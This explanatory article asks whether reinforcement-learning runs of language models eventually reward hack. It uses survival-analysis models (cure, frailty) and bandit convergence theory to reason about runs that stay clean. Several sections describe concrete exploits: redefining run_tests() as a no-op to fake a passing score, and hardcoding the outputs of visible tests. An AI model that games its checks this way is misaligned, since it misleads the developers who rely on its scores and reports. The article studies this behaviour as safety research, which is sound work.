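# Do some reinforcement learning runs never reward hack, or would all of them eventually?

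## What does it mean to say a training run would never hack?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, especially for tasks such as programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer. The score, called the reward, is often an imperfect measure of what the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to earn the reward without doing the intended task, and the behaviour that earns it is called an exploit.

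Reward hacking does not always appear, even when the same flaw is there to find. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports ten runs of one training recipe, using a small language model and a set of easier programming problems. By step 400, six runs had learned to exploit a flaw in the reward and four had not. Those four may have settled into ordinary problem-solving for good, or they might have found the exploit with more training, say by step 4,000. Anyone who uses short experiments to judge a longer training run needs to know which.

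A recipe here is everything that repeated runs share: the starting model, the training data, the reward, the algorithm and the settings. A run is one complete execution of the recipe. A step is one update of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

### How training reinforces an exploit

At each step, the training program picks a batch of problems and has the model attempt each one several times. Each attempt is called a rollout. A scoring program gives every rollout a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. Wong and colleagues used 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, so each update used 256 rollouts.

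"Better" needs a standard of comparison. Their algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a problem. GRPO drops that network and compares the rollouts on a problem with one another. If a group of rollouts earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

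A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The full training objective, which *DAPO* (2025) sets out, also limits the size of each change and adds a KL penalty, a term that pulls the model back towards a reference version of itself.

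The flaw in the coding task is that the model can replace the function that tests its answer. Each prompt tells the model that its solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", without showing the function. In Python, a new definition replaces an earlier one with the same name, so if the model's answer includes its own run_tests(), the scoring program calls that version and the real tests never run. The replacement can do nothing at all, because running without an error counts as a pass. An answer earns 0.5 for compiling and a further 3.0 for passing, so a fake pass earns the same 3.5 as a real one.

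Suppose that fifteen of sixteen rollouts fail a hard problem and the sixteenth happens to define its own run_tests(). The failures earn 0.5 each and the exploit earns 3.5. The group's mean is then 0.69 and its standard deviation is 0.73, which gives the exploit an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. Now suppose that eight of the other fifteen solve the problem properly. The exploit's advantage drops to +0.88, and the eight correct solutions receive the same advantage because GRPO computes it from rewards alone.

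### Why repeated runs differ

A language model writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution. At the start of training, the model almost never writes a definition of run_tests(). In one run, the first such definition may appear early, on a problem that every other rollout fails, and receive a large advantage. In another, it may appear on a problem that most rollouts solve and receive a smaller advantage, or it may not appear for a hundred steps. Each reinforced hack makes the next one more likely, so a small early difference between two runs can grow into a large one.

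The order of the problems also varies between runs, because Wong and colleagues gave each run a different seed, a number that fixes its random choices, including how the data is shuffled. Their training set held 992 problems. At 16 problems per step, a run goes through the set once every 62 steps, or about six and a half times by step 400. The shuffle therefore partly determines which problems the model is working on when it first finds the exploit.

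Random sampling can make runs differ even when the problems come in the same order. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models mostly on the same run_tests() exploit but counted the order of the problems as part of the recipe. Repeated runs with the same order still began to hack at different steps, so they set out to predict a spread of starting times for each recipe rather than a single step. If a favourable order can protect a run, their definition would make that protection a property of the recipe, but this report counts it as luck because the order varies between runs, including the four clean ones.

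### Onset, censoring and hazard

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long something takes to happen. Medical researchers use it for the time until a death or a relapse, and engineers use it for the time until a part fails. Its terms apply to training runs with little change.

Onset is the step at which a run first meets a study's criterion for hacking. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once exploiting responses outnumber correct ones, while Deng and colleagues require at least half of a step's rollouts to hack. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply twelve pairs of thresholds to two smoothed signals and use the most common resulting step. Because these criteria differ, onset steps from different studies are not directly comparable.

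The horizon is the step at which the experimenters stop a run, here step 400. A run that reaches the horizon without onset is called censored. It might have started hacking later or never, and the data do not distinguish the two. All four clean runs are censored at step 400. When Deng and colleagues score their predictions, they record such runs as if onset occurred at the horizon, which has little effect on a median when most runs hack. Doing so here would be a serious mistake, because it would count the only runs that might never hack as runs that did.

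The survival function S(t) is the probability that a run has not hacked by step t. It starts at 1 and never rises. When four of ten runs have not hacked by step 400, the estimate of S(400) is 0.4, but with so few runs the usual 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.12 to 0.74.

The hazard is the probability of onset at the next step for a run that has not yet hacked. If the hazard had been the same at every step, a value of about 0.0023, or one chance in 440, would lead to S(400) = 0.4. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the sum of the hazards up to step t, so H(400) is 400 × 0.0023, or 0.92. It is not a probability and can rise above 1. In continuous time

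S(t) = exp(−H(t))

and for steps with a small hazard the formula is very nearly exact. Putting in 0.92 gives back 0.40.

Whether the four clean runs would hack by step 4,000 depends on the hazard after step 400. If the hazard stays at 0.0023, H(4,000) is 9.2 and S(4,000) is about 0.0001, so all four would almost certainly have hacked by then. If it drops to zero at step 400, S(4,000) is still 0.4 and all four are still clean. Statisticians have models for both cases, and the data fit either one, with six runs that hacked by step 400 and four censored there.

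### Three meanings of "never"

"These runs never hacked" can simply mean that hacking had not started by the time the runs ended. That is true of the four runs, and no statistical model is needed to establish it. People draw different conclusions from it. Wang and colleagues trained a model against AI judges with deliberately planted biases, saw no hacking in two of their eight settings, and suggested that the model might need many more steps to discover those biases. Wong and colleagues chose the length of their runs so that hacking, where it occurred, would have time to take hold fully. On that view, a run that has not hacked by the end is less likely to be one that would have hacked later.

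A developer planning a longer run usually cares about a more practical meaning, that the chance of hacking is too small to matter in any run that anyone would carry out. This meaning requires a maximum run length and a tolerance. With a maximum of 100,000 steps and a tolerance of 1%, the claim is that a run still clean at step 400 has at most a 1% chance of hacking by step 100,000. This can be true even if the hazard is above zero, for example if it averages one in ten million per step.

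Strictly, saying that a run would never hack means that it would not hack no matter how long training continued with the same recipe. We call such a run immune, and the immune fraction is the share of a recipe's runs that are immune. A run may be immune from its first step or become immune during training.

The practical and strict meanings can lead to opposite conclusions about a training recipe. At a constant hazard of one in ten million per step, no run is immune, but half of the runs would still be clean after nearly seven million steps, and a developer could reasonably ignore the risk. A recipe with an immune fraction of 0.4 could still be a bad choice, because a new run would have a 60% chance of eventually hacking.

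Continuing a run indefinitely also requires a rule for the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Both Wong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues lower it along a cosine curve during the run. If it fell to zero and stayed there, the model would stop changing, and a run that had not hacked by then would be trivially immune. If the experimenters instead stretched the curve over 4,000 steps, the learning rates in the first 400 would change, so those steps would no longer be the ones already observed. The question is only meaningful if the continued run keeps updating the model on the same stock of problems, at a learning rate that does not shrink toward zero. Even then, nobody can watch a run forever, so strict immunity has to be inferred, either from how the hazard changes over time or from knowledge of how training works.

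Mathematically, the question is whether S(t) tends to zero as t grows. If it does, every run eventually hacks and the immune fraction is zero. If it levels off above zero, that level is the immune fraction. It is also possible that only some of the four clean runs are immune. For example, if S(t) fell from 0.4 at step 400 to a floor of 0.25, we would expect two or three of the four to stay clean for good and the rest to hack later.

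S(t) tends to zero if and only if H(t) grows without limit. A falling hazard can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on how fast it falls. If each further 400 steps adds half as much cumulative hazard as the 400 before, H(t) never passes 1.83 and S(t) levels off at 0.16. If the hazard instead falls in proportion to 1/t, so that it halves whenever the length of the run doubles, H(t) grows ever more slowly but without limit, and S(t) goes to zero.

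Any answer applies to one recipe and one exploit. Using harder problems or more rollouts per problem makes a different recipe, with its own S(t). A run that is immune to the run_tests() exploit may still learn another. In a second task that Deng and colleagues studied, an answer could earn full reward by passing just the examples printed in the prompt, and models learned to hardcode those examples' outputs instead of solving the problem. A developer could also repair the scoring program so that no answer can replace run_tests(). Every run would then be immune to that exploit, but the recipe would be different.

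## How do the two kinds of survival model differ?

The survival curve S(t) levels off above zero in a cure model and falls to zero in a proper model. The name "cure" comes from cancer research, where some treated patients never relapse. Traditional survival models are proper. They assume that everyone would eventually have the event, as Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues note in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026).

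### A fixed share of immune runs

The simplest cure model is a mixture of two groups. A share q of the runs are immune and the rest are susceptible. If S_u(t) is the probability that a susceptible run has not hacked by step t, then for all runs together

S(t) = q + (1 − q) S_u(t)

The share of susceptible runs that have not yet hacked, S_u(t), falls to zero over time, so the share of all runs that have not hacked, S(t), falls to q, the immune share. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) sets the event time of an immune unit to infinity, so every immune run is censored.

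For example, if q is 0.3 and susceptible runs have a constant hazard of 0.0049, then S_u(400) is 0.14 and S(400) is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.14, or 0.40. This matches the four clean runs in ten that Wong and colleagues saw. Out of 100 runs, 30 are immune, 60 have hacked by step 400, and 10 are susceptible but still clean, so a run that is clean at step 400 has a 30 in 40 chance of being immune. In general, the chance is q/S(t), which rises the longer a run stays clean.

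The hazard for the runs as a group falls from 0.0034 at the start to 0.0012 at step 400, although no single run's hazard changes. This happens because susceptible runs hack and drop out, so immune runs make up a growing share of the remaining runs. Schmidt and Witte (1987), in *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models*, give this as the reason split population models suit data in which the hazard drops quickly.

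Statisticians usually estimate q by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. Each run contributes one factor. A run that hacked at step t must have been susceptible, so it contributes

(1 − q) f_u(t)

where f_u(t) is the probability density of onset at step t for a susceptible run. A run censored at horizon T was either immune or susceptible and late, so it contributes

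q + (1 − q) S_u(T)

The likelihood is the product of these factors over all the runs. With the values above, a run that hacked at step 150 contributes 0.7 × 0.00235, or 0.0016, and each of the four clean runs contributes 0.40. *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (Musta, Patilea and Van Keilegom, 2022) uses the same product but lets q and S_u depend on each unit's characteristics.

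A clean run's factor would also be 0.40 if q were 0.4 and every susceptible run had already hacked, or if q were zero and S_u(400) were 0.4. Only the onset steps of the runs that hacked can provide evidence for one of these combinations over another, and six onsets are very few for that.

### Models in which every run hacks

Setting q to zero gives a proper model. Three common ones appear below, where b is a time scale and c controls the shape.

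| Model | S(t) | H(t) | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard h | exp(−ht) | ht | the same at every step |
| Weibull | exp(−(t/b)^c) | (t/b)^c | falls if c < 1, rises if c > 1 |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/b)^c) | ln(1 + (t/b)^c) | rises and then falls if c > 1, otherwise only falls |

In all three models, H(t) grows without limit. In a Weibull model with c = 0.5, the hazard halves each time the run becomes four times as long, but H(t) doubles. In the log-logistic model, the hazard late in a run is close to c/t, so each further doubling of the run's length multiplies S(t) by about 1/2^c. With c = 1, roughly half of the runs that are still clean hack during each doubling.

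The hazard in the run_tests() task probably starts low and rises as training reinforces the first few exploits. A Weibull model can represent that rise, unlike a constant-hazard model, but its hazard can't fall again afterward. That limit was a problem for Schmidt and Witte's data on people released from prison, whose hazard of going back rose at first and then fell fast. Log-logistic and lognormal models, which allow the hazard to rise and then fall, fitted the prison data noticeably better than the constant-hazard and Weibull models did.

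### Immune from the start, or immune by surviving

Any survival curve that levels off above zero has a finite total hazard, but the hazard can fall toward zero for different reasons. In a mixture, it falls because the susceptible runs have all hacked. It could also fall if all runs were alike and faced the same hazard at each step, high at first and then declining, perhaps because the model solves more problems properly and the exploit earns a smaller advantage. The runs that got through the dangerous period would then be immune, even though they were no different from the others at the start.

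Statisticians have a cure model that suits this second case, the promotion time model:

S(t) = exp(−θF(t))

Here F(t) rises from 0 to 1 and θ is the total hazard, so the immune fraction is exp(−θ). The name comes from cancer biology. *Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines* (Bremhorst and Lambert, 2013) describes each patient as having a random number of cancer-causing cells, θ on average. Each cell takes a random time to grow into a detectable tumour, and the patient falls ill when the first one does. Patients with no such cells are cured. In this account, each patient is immune or not from the outset, but the formula fits equally well if all patients are the same and share a hazard that fades.

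Take the halving hazard from the previous section, for which θ is 1.83, S(400) is 0.40 and the floor is 0.16. Bremhorst and Lambert give a formula for rewriting such a curve as a mixture:

S_u(t) = (S(t) − exp(−θ)) / (1 − exp(−θ))

In the mixture model, 16 of 100 runs were immune before training began and 84 were susceptible. At step 400, 24 of the susceptible runs are still clean, a share of 0.24/0.84, or 0.29. In the model with a shared, fading hazard, all 100 runs start out the same. Forty are clean at step 400, and each of those has a 40% chance of staying clean for good, so about 16 never hack in this model too.

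The two curves agree at every step, so onset steps alone could not tell them apart, even with an unlimited number of endless runs. The same rewriting works for any curve with a floor above zero. A fitted value of q therefore estimates how many runs never hack, but it is not evidence that those runs were different at the start. Such evidence would have to come from knowledge of what happens during training.

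### When some runs are just slow

A curve can also flatten when no runs are immune. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 50 are fast, with a hazard of 1 in 100 per step, and 50 are slow, with a hazard of 1 in 2,000. By step 400, about 58 have hacked, including nearly all of the fast ones. Only about 8 more hack in the next 400 steps. The remaining runs would all hack eventually, because each still has the same hazard as before, but the flatter curve could lead someone to conclude that most of them are immune.

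Models of this kind are called frailty models, after the medical idea that some patients are frailer than others. Each run has a hidden multiplier Z, its frailty, and its hazard is Z times a baseline. The usual choice is to draw Z from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with mean 1 and variance k. If the baseline hazard is a constant L, a run with frailty Z is still clean at step t with probability exp(−ZLt). Averaging over all the possible values of Z gives

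S(t) = (1 + kLt)^(−1/k)

and a hazard for the whole group of

L / (1 + kLt)

When k is close to zero, the runs are nearly identical and the formula approaches exp(−Lt), the constant-hazard model. As k grows, the curve's early decline becomes steeper relative to its later decline.

With k = 2 and L = 0.0066, S(400) is again 0.40. By step 400, the group's hazard has fallen from 0.0066 to about 0.0011, a sixth of its starting value, even though no individual run's hazard has changed. H(t) is ln(1 + kLt)/k, which grows without limit, so S(t) goes to zero, but very slowly, with 1% of runs still clean after about 760,000 steps.

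The long tail comes from runs with very low hazard. When k = 2, about 8% of runs have less than a hundredth of the average hazard. Their hazard is still above zero, so none of them is strictly immune, but many may be immune in practice.

*Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026) applies the same mathematics to pools of loans. It proves that a group with gamma frailty and constant individual hazards is observationally equivalent to a group whose members all share one declining hazard. A falling hazard across training runs therefore does not by itself show that training is making a model safer, because the runs most likely to hack may already have done so.

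The gamma distribution is convenient because it gives a short formula, but its use also has a theoretical basis. *Shifting attention to old age* (2019), a study of mortality among the very old, cites a proof by Abbring and van den Berg that the differences among survivors approach a gamma distribution in a large class of frailty models. Not every population behaves this way. In the example with fast and slow runs, the group's hazard stops falling once only slow runs are left, and the curve then drops exponentially.

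### Combining frailty and immunity

Susceptible runs can differ in speed while others are immune. The direct way to allow for both is to put the gamma formula into the mixture:

S(t) = q + (1 − q)(1 + kLt)^(−1/k)

*A Weibull Mixture Cure Frailty Model for High-dimensional Covariates* (2024) uses a more general version of this model, which reduces to the mixture alone if k is zero and to the frailty model alone if q is zero.

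Another approach includes the immune runs in the frailty distribution. In the compound Poisson model, a run's frailty is the sum of a random number of pieces of hazard, each with a size drawn from a gamma distribution. A run with no pieces has a frailty of exactly zero and can never hack. Aalen introduced the model, and in *Modelling heterogeneity in survival analysis by the compound Poisson distribution* he fitted it to marriage rates and fertility, where some people never have the event.

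Wienke, Locatelli and Yashin (2006), in *The Modelling of a Cure Fraction in Bivariate Time-to-Event Data*, give its survival function. With a constant baseline hazard L, frailty variance k and a shape parameter g, it is

S(t) = exp(−((1 − g)/(gk)) × [(1 + kLt/(1 − g))^g − 1])

The group's hazard is

L / (1 + kLt/(1 − g))^(1 − g)

If g is negative, this hazard eventually falls faster than 1/t, so its total over time is finite and a share exp((1 − g)/(gk)) of the runs are immune. For g = −1 and k = 2, the share is exp(−1), or 37%. In the limit g = 0, the formula becomes gamma frailty, the hazard eventually falls only as fast as 1/t, and no runs are immune.

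Wienke and colleagues fitted this model to the records of 5,857 pairs of Swedish female twins, with 715 cases of breast cancer. They estimated g at −0.052, with a standard error of 0.096. That value of g implies an immune share of 66%, but it is well within one standard error of zero, which would imply that no one is immune. They also fitted two mixture models to the same twins and got immune shares of 80% and 90%, depending on whether frailty among susceptible women followed a gamma or a lognormal distribution. The immune share was this uncertain even with more than 11,000 women followed for about forty years, so with ten training runs the estimate will depend heavily on the choice of model.

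### What "cured" has meant

Cure models began with Boag, who in 1949 studied follow-up records from English cancer centres. Survival times among patients who died of their cancer roughly followed a lognormal distribution, but many others were alive and free of symptoms years later. Boag concluded that treatment had "permanently cured" some of them. A cured patient could still die, but not of that cancer.

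Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, reanalysed data on 121 women with breast cancer and estimated that 30% were cured, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 48%. The survival curve is flat after about 90 months, except for one death at 120.6 months.

Berkson and Gage followed in 1952 with a simpler model, in which uncured patients had a constant hazard of dying from the disease (Amico and Van Keilegom, *Cure models in survival analysis*, 2017). They considered patients cured if, after treatment, they died only at the normal rate for the general population. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend a similarly modest definition when the event is death from any cause. Since nobody is immune to death, they define the cure fraction as the share of patients whose hazard becomes negligible after long enough. In practice, saying that a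 training run "never" reward hacks means something close to this.

Farewell extended the mixture model to let the chance of being susceptible vary between individuals. In a 1977 analysis of breast cancer risk, which Wienke and colleagues summarise, the susceptible share was about 1.5% for women with none of four risk factors and 27% for women with all four. The rest were immune rather than cured, because they would never develop the disease. In 1982 Farewell also let the timing of the event depend on individual characteristics. Applied to training runs, that version would let one recipe setting change the fraction of runs that are immune and another change only how soon the susceptible runs hack.

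Schmidt and Witte studied people released from North Carolina prisons in 1977 and 1978. They found that race and sex were related to whether people eventually returned to prison but not to when. Two features of the earlier offence were related to when people returned but not to whether they did. The "immune" group was people who would never return to a North Carolina prison, so it could include someone who committed another crime without being caught or who went to prison in another state.

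Schmidt and Witte fitted their models to 1,540 people and tested the predictions on another 3,078, with 70 to 81 months of follow-up. Adding an immune group to the lognormal model cut the largest gap between the predicted and actual share of people returning from 3.7 percentage points to 0.5. The improved model predicted that 45% would eventually return, whereas the five proper models implied that between 52% and 94% would return within 25 years. The test on new people strongly supports the shape of the curve over the first six years or so, but it covers only that period, so it cannot confirm the 45%. For that, Schmidt and Witte relied on a few much longer studies, which suggested that about half would eventually return.

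Engineers have the best reason to believe in two distinct groups. Meeker's *Limited failure population life tests* considers integrated circuits, a small proportion of which have a manufacturing defect that will eventually make them fail. Circuits without a defect have practically no chance of failing under controlled conditions. *Motivation for the study*, a teaching page on reliability data, describes a test of 4,156 circuits at high temperature and humidity, in which only 28 had failed when the test stopped after 1,370 hours. The physical explanation supports the cure model in a way the failure times alone could not.

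The same idea is harder to apply when the cause is less clear. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) tests an extended version on computer disk drives. In this version, some drives are prone to early failure and all of them eventually wear out. The estimated share of prone drives is 3.3% for a typical drive model, but the paper treats this number as a parameter of the curve and not as a count of defective drives, because the data do not show which drives are prone. A rival statistical model, in which two Weibull processes compete to cause each failure, fitted the existing data slightly worse but gave slightly better forecasts in eight years out of nine.

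## Why might every run find the exploit in the end?

The first argument for a proper model, in which every run eventually finds the exploit, is the number of attempts. A training run draws hundreds of rollouts at every step, so even a very unlikely answer will turn up if training goes on for long enough. If that answer earns a high reward, each appearance makes the next one more likely. On this view, a run that has not found the exploit by step 400 has either made too few attempts or been unlucky.

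A run comes to reward hack in two stages. The first is discovery, when a rollout first uses the exploit and earns the reward for it. The second is takeover, when reinforcement makes the exploit more common until the run meets the criterion for onset. Every run will eventually hack only if both stages are certain to happen.

### Discovery

Let p be the probability that a single rollout uses the exploit successfully, and let N be the number of rollouts per step. The chance that all N rollouts miss the exploit is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit in a step is

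1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, the chance that a run discovers the exploit in a given step is close to Np. The chance that it has not discovered the exploit after t steps is (1 − p)^(Nt), which approaches zero as t grows for any fixed p above zero. This is the constant-hazard model applied to discovery alone.

If each rollout has a 10⁻⁷ chance of sampling an exploit and a recipe uses 256 rollouts per step, a 400-step run draws 102,400 rollouts and has about a 1% chance of sampling the exploit even once. Ten such runs would all miss it about 90% of the time, and an experimenter could easily conclude that the recipe was safe. But 10⁸ rollouts, which take about 390,000 steps, would contain ten hits on average, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

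In practice p differs between problems, which slows discovery somewhat. Suppose that 9% of attempts use the exploit on one problem in a hundred, and none do on the rest, so the average p is 0.09%. With 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, each step has about a 12% chance of finding the exploit, compared with 21% if every problem had the average p. The run would still almost certainly find it within one pass through the training set.

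### When takeover sets the timing

In an earlier version of the run_tests() experiment, from December 2025, the model hacked or tried to hack in about 0.09% of its answers before training. At that rate, with 256 rollouts per step, there was a 21% chance of at least one such answer in a step and a 99% chance within 20 steps. Yet the model took about 80 to 100 steps to start hacking regularly. Even at the starting rate, it would have produced about 18 such answers by step 80, so the delay came mostly from the takeover stage.

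The 0.09% includes failed attempts, so it makes discovery look faster than it was. If only a tenth of those answers earned a fake pass, discovery would take 43 steps on average, about half of the observed time. The time would also vary widely, with a tenth of runs finding the exploit within 5 steps and another tenth needing 100 or more. The observed onset, between 80 and 100 steps, fits that spread poorly, but the experiment had only three runs.

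The same arithmetic applies to the four clean runs in the later experiment. If the model kept sampling the exploit at a similar rate, each run would have produced about 92 hacks or attempts by step 400. It is therefore unlikely that these runs stayed clean because they never found the exploit. Either reinforcement failed to establish the exploit or training made it rarer.

A model can still account for the clean runs if it gives each discovery of the exploit a fixed chance of starting a takeover. If that chance were 1%, a run with 92 discoveries would stay clean 40% of the time, which happens to match the four runs in ten. After 4,000 steps and ten times as many discoveries, the chance of staying clean would be about 0.01%. The argument fails if the chance of takeover per discovery shrinks quickly enough during training.

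How quickly an exploit takes over depends on what it competes with. A lone hack in a group of G rollouts gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is about 3.9 when G is sixteen. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the advantage nearly three times as large in a group of eight, and up to about ten times as large in groups of 64 to 128.

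Correct answers in the group shrink the hack's advantage. This may be why Wong and colleagues found that hacking began about 70 steps later, on average, when the training problems were easier. The untrained model solved 49% of the easier problems, compared with 20% of the standard set.

Reinforcement on one problem also affects the model's answers to others, because the same weights produce every answer. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B, which could earn reward in training by overriding the program that checked its answers. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, its hacking rate rose from 0.03 before reinforcement learning to 0.17 afterward. There it used a different hack, writing code to fit the visible tests.

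### Simulating takeover

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that represents both stages. It replaces the language model with a table that gives, for each training problem, the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. They estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the untrained model, with 1,024 answers per problem for the run_tests() task. The simulator then repeats these operations:

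1. It picks the problems that the recipe schedules for the step and randomly draws the number of answers of each kind from the table.
2. It gives each answer a reward and compares it with the other answers to the same problem, as GRPO does.
3. It combines the results into a signal that changes the probabilities for every problem, including those that were not in the batch.

The third operation represents the spread of hacking. Each problem has two learned sets of numbers, one for how strongly its answers influence other problems and one for how strongly it responds to them. The simulator works with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If D is the amount by which training has shifted a problem's log-odds of hacking so far, the signal for the next change is

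g = A × D + b

Both A and b depend on the answers just drawn. A strengthens or weakens the existing shift, while b adds a new one, so hacks on one problem can start a shift on another problem where the model has never hacked. The simulator smooths g over recent steps, scales it by the learning rate and adds it to D. Repeating the simulation with new random draws gives a distribution of onset steps.

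Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then used it to predict onset for a model with 4 billion under eight recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict another five gave an error of 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual onset, versus 0.67 for the real runs. One recipe, with a low learning rate, had zero error under both methods, probably because most of its runs reached the horizon and were counted as having their onset there. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

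These results are good evidence that sampling and reinforcement explain much of the timing of onset over a few hundred steps, but weaker evidence that every run would hack. The probability of hacking is never zero in the simulator, because Deng and colleagues assign a small positive value when the initial sample contains no hacks. That sample had about a million answers, so an exploit with p = 10⁻⁷ would have only a one in ten chance of appearing in it. For an exploit that rare, the predicted time of discovery would depend largely on the assigned value.

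Some models that hacked more before training took much longer to reach onset than models that hacked less. This makes sense if the timing depends on how quickly an exploit takes over once it is discovered, since the initial hacking rate mainly affects how soon that discovery happens. In the task where the prompt shows example tests, wrong solutions that passed only the examples were fairly common at first. Hardcoded answers were initially much rarer but came to dominate.

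The simulator can also rank problems by how strongly their hacks spread. The top-ranked problem in that task is to count the ways to colour a grid. One rollout listed the answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for all others.

Runs with more rollouts per problem started reward hacking earlier. Deng and colleagues explain this by discovery, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. But if 0.09% of rollouts contain the hack, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem only shortens the average wait for discovery from about five steps to two. Any speedup beyond those roughly three steps must come from the hack taking over faster once it is found.

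A rough calculation suggests that sampling more rollouts per group strengthens the push toward hacking. If each rollout has a small probability p of hacking and no other rollout succeeds, a group of G rollouts contains a hack with probability about Gp. The hack's advantage is √(G − 1), and averaging over the group divides its effect by G. The expected push toward hacking is then about p√(G − 1), which roughly doubles when G rises from 16 to 64.

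The order of the problems also affected when hacking began. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings, then tested them in real training. Hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orderings. One standard ordering put easy problems first, and hacking tended to start early with it, perhaps because this left the hard problems together late in training, when few correct answers competed with the exploit. Such a delay may be very useful to a developer, but it is compatible with a proper model, in which every run eventually hacks.

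### A theorem that guarantees convergence

There is also a mathematical argument that a learner like this always finds the best option. It comes from the study of bandits, a simple setting in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K actions, each with an unknown average reward. The name refers to slot machines. The stochastic gradient bandit algorithm keeps a score θ(a) for each action a and chooses a with probability

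π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / (sum of exp(θ) over all actions)

This formula, called the softmax, gives every action a probability above zero. After choosing action a and receiving reward R, the algorithm changes the scores at a learning rate η:

θ(a) increases by η(1 − π(a))R

θ(b) decreases by ηπ(b)R, for every other action b

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that, with a small, constant learning rate, the probability of the best action converges to 1 almost surely (with probability 1). *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the result to any constant learning rate.

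The algorithm has no separate mechanism to make it explore, so the proof has to rule out that it settles on a worse action and never tries the best one again. Mei and colleagues showed that an action's probability at step t cannot fall faster than about 1/t. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so does the sum of each action's probabilities over time, and the algorithm tries every action infinitely often. The two kinds of survival model also differ in whether this sum grows without limit, with the hazard in place of the probability of trying an action.

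Intuitively, updates shrink as π(a) approaches 1, because the factor 1 − π(a) approaches zero and further rewards for a barely raise its score. π(a) therefore grows slowly enough that the algorithm keeps sampling other actions. Over time, the average effect of the rewards outweighs the noise, and the best action becomes more likely relative to the others.

If the exploit is the best action, the theorem implies that S(t) goes to zero and the immune fraction is zero, but it doesn't specify how soon. Let Δ be the gap in average reward between the best action and the next best. While the best action is rare, its probability π grows by an amount roughly proportional to ηΔπ² per step. The time it takes to become common is therefore proportional to 1/π at the start, so an action that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. Mei and colleagues proved that such delays can occur and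 observed them in simulations.

In *Small steps no more*, ten runs at each of four learning rates had a million steps to find the best of four actions. All the runs at the two lower rates succeeded. One of the ten runs at the second-highest rate and three of the ten at the highest were still far from the best reward at the end. Another run had recovered after a long period with almost no progress. From the million-step data alone, a statistician might well estimate that 30% of runs at the highest rate would never find the best action, although the theorem implies that this fraction is zero.

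Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, measured this more precisely, with 10,000 runs at each learning rate and two actions whose average rewards differed by Δ = 0.1. They counted a run as failed if its total shortfall in reward was worse than that of choosing at random. The share of failed runs was:

| Learning rate | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
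|---|---|---|---|
| Δ/2 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Δ | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2Δ | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 5Δ | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

At the highest learning rate, each doubling of the run's length multiplies the failed share by about 0.88. Baudry and colleagues conjecture that, in hard cases, a related measure of failure falls in proportion to t^(−Δ/η), which would give a factor of 0.87 per doubling. At that pace, the failed share would take about 18 billion steps to reach 1%. A proper model can therefore be correct for a recipe even if its unlucky runs go without hacking for longer than anyone would train them.

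### Does the theorem apply to language models?

The most important assumption is that the exploit earns more reward, on average, than anything else the model could do. In the run_tests() task, a fake pass always earns the full 3.5, while honest attempts average about 1.1 for a model that solves 20% of problems. The exploit earns more until the model solves every problem, but the gap narrows as the model improves. On a problem it solves 95% of the time, honest attempts average 3.35.

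The algorithm is slowest and most dependent on luck when the gap between actions is small. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) analyses a case with two nearly equal actions and many much worse ones. Unless the learning rate is very small, the algorithm in effect picks one of the two at random while eliminating the bad ones. It can then stay with the slightly worse action for a very long time.

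Whether the exploit gets a higher reward also depends on how one defines an action. If an action is a complete answer, every correct solution and every fake pass gets the same reward, 3.5. Neither convergence proof covers such ties, because both assume that no two actions have the same average reward. Mei and colleagues argue that when two actions tie for best, the one that is already more probable keeps gaining probability until it dominates. A model that had learned to solve a problem honestly could then keep doing so forever.

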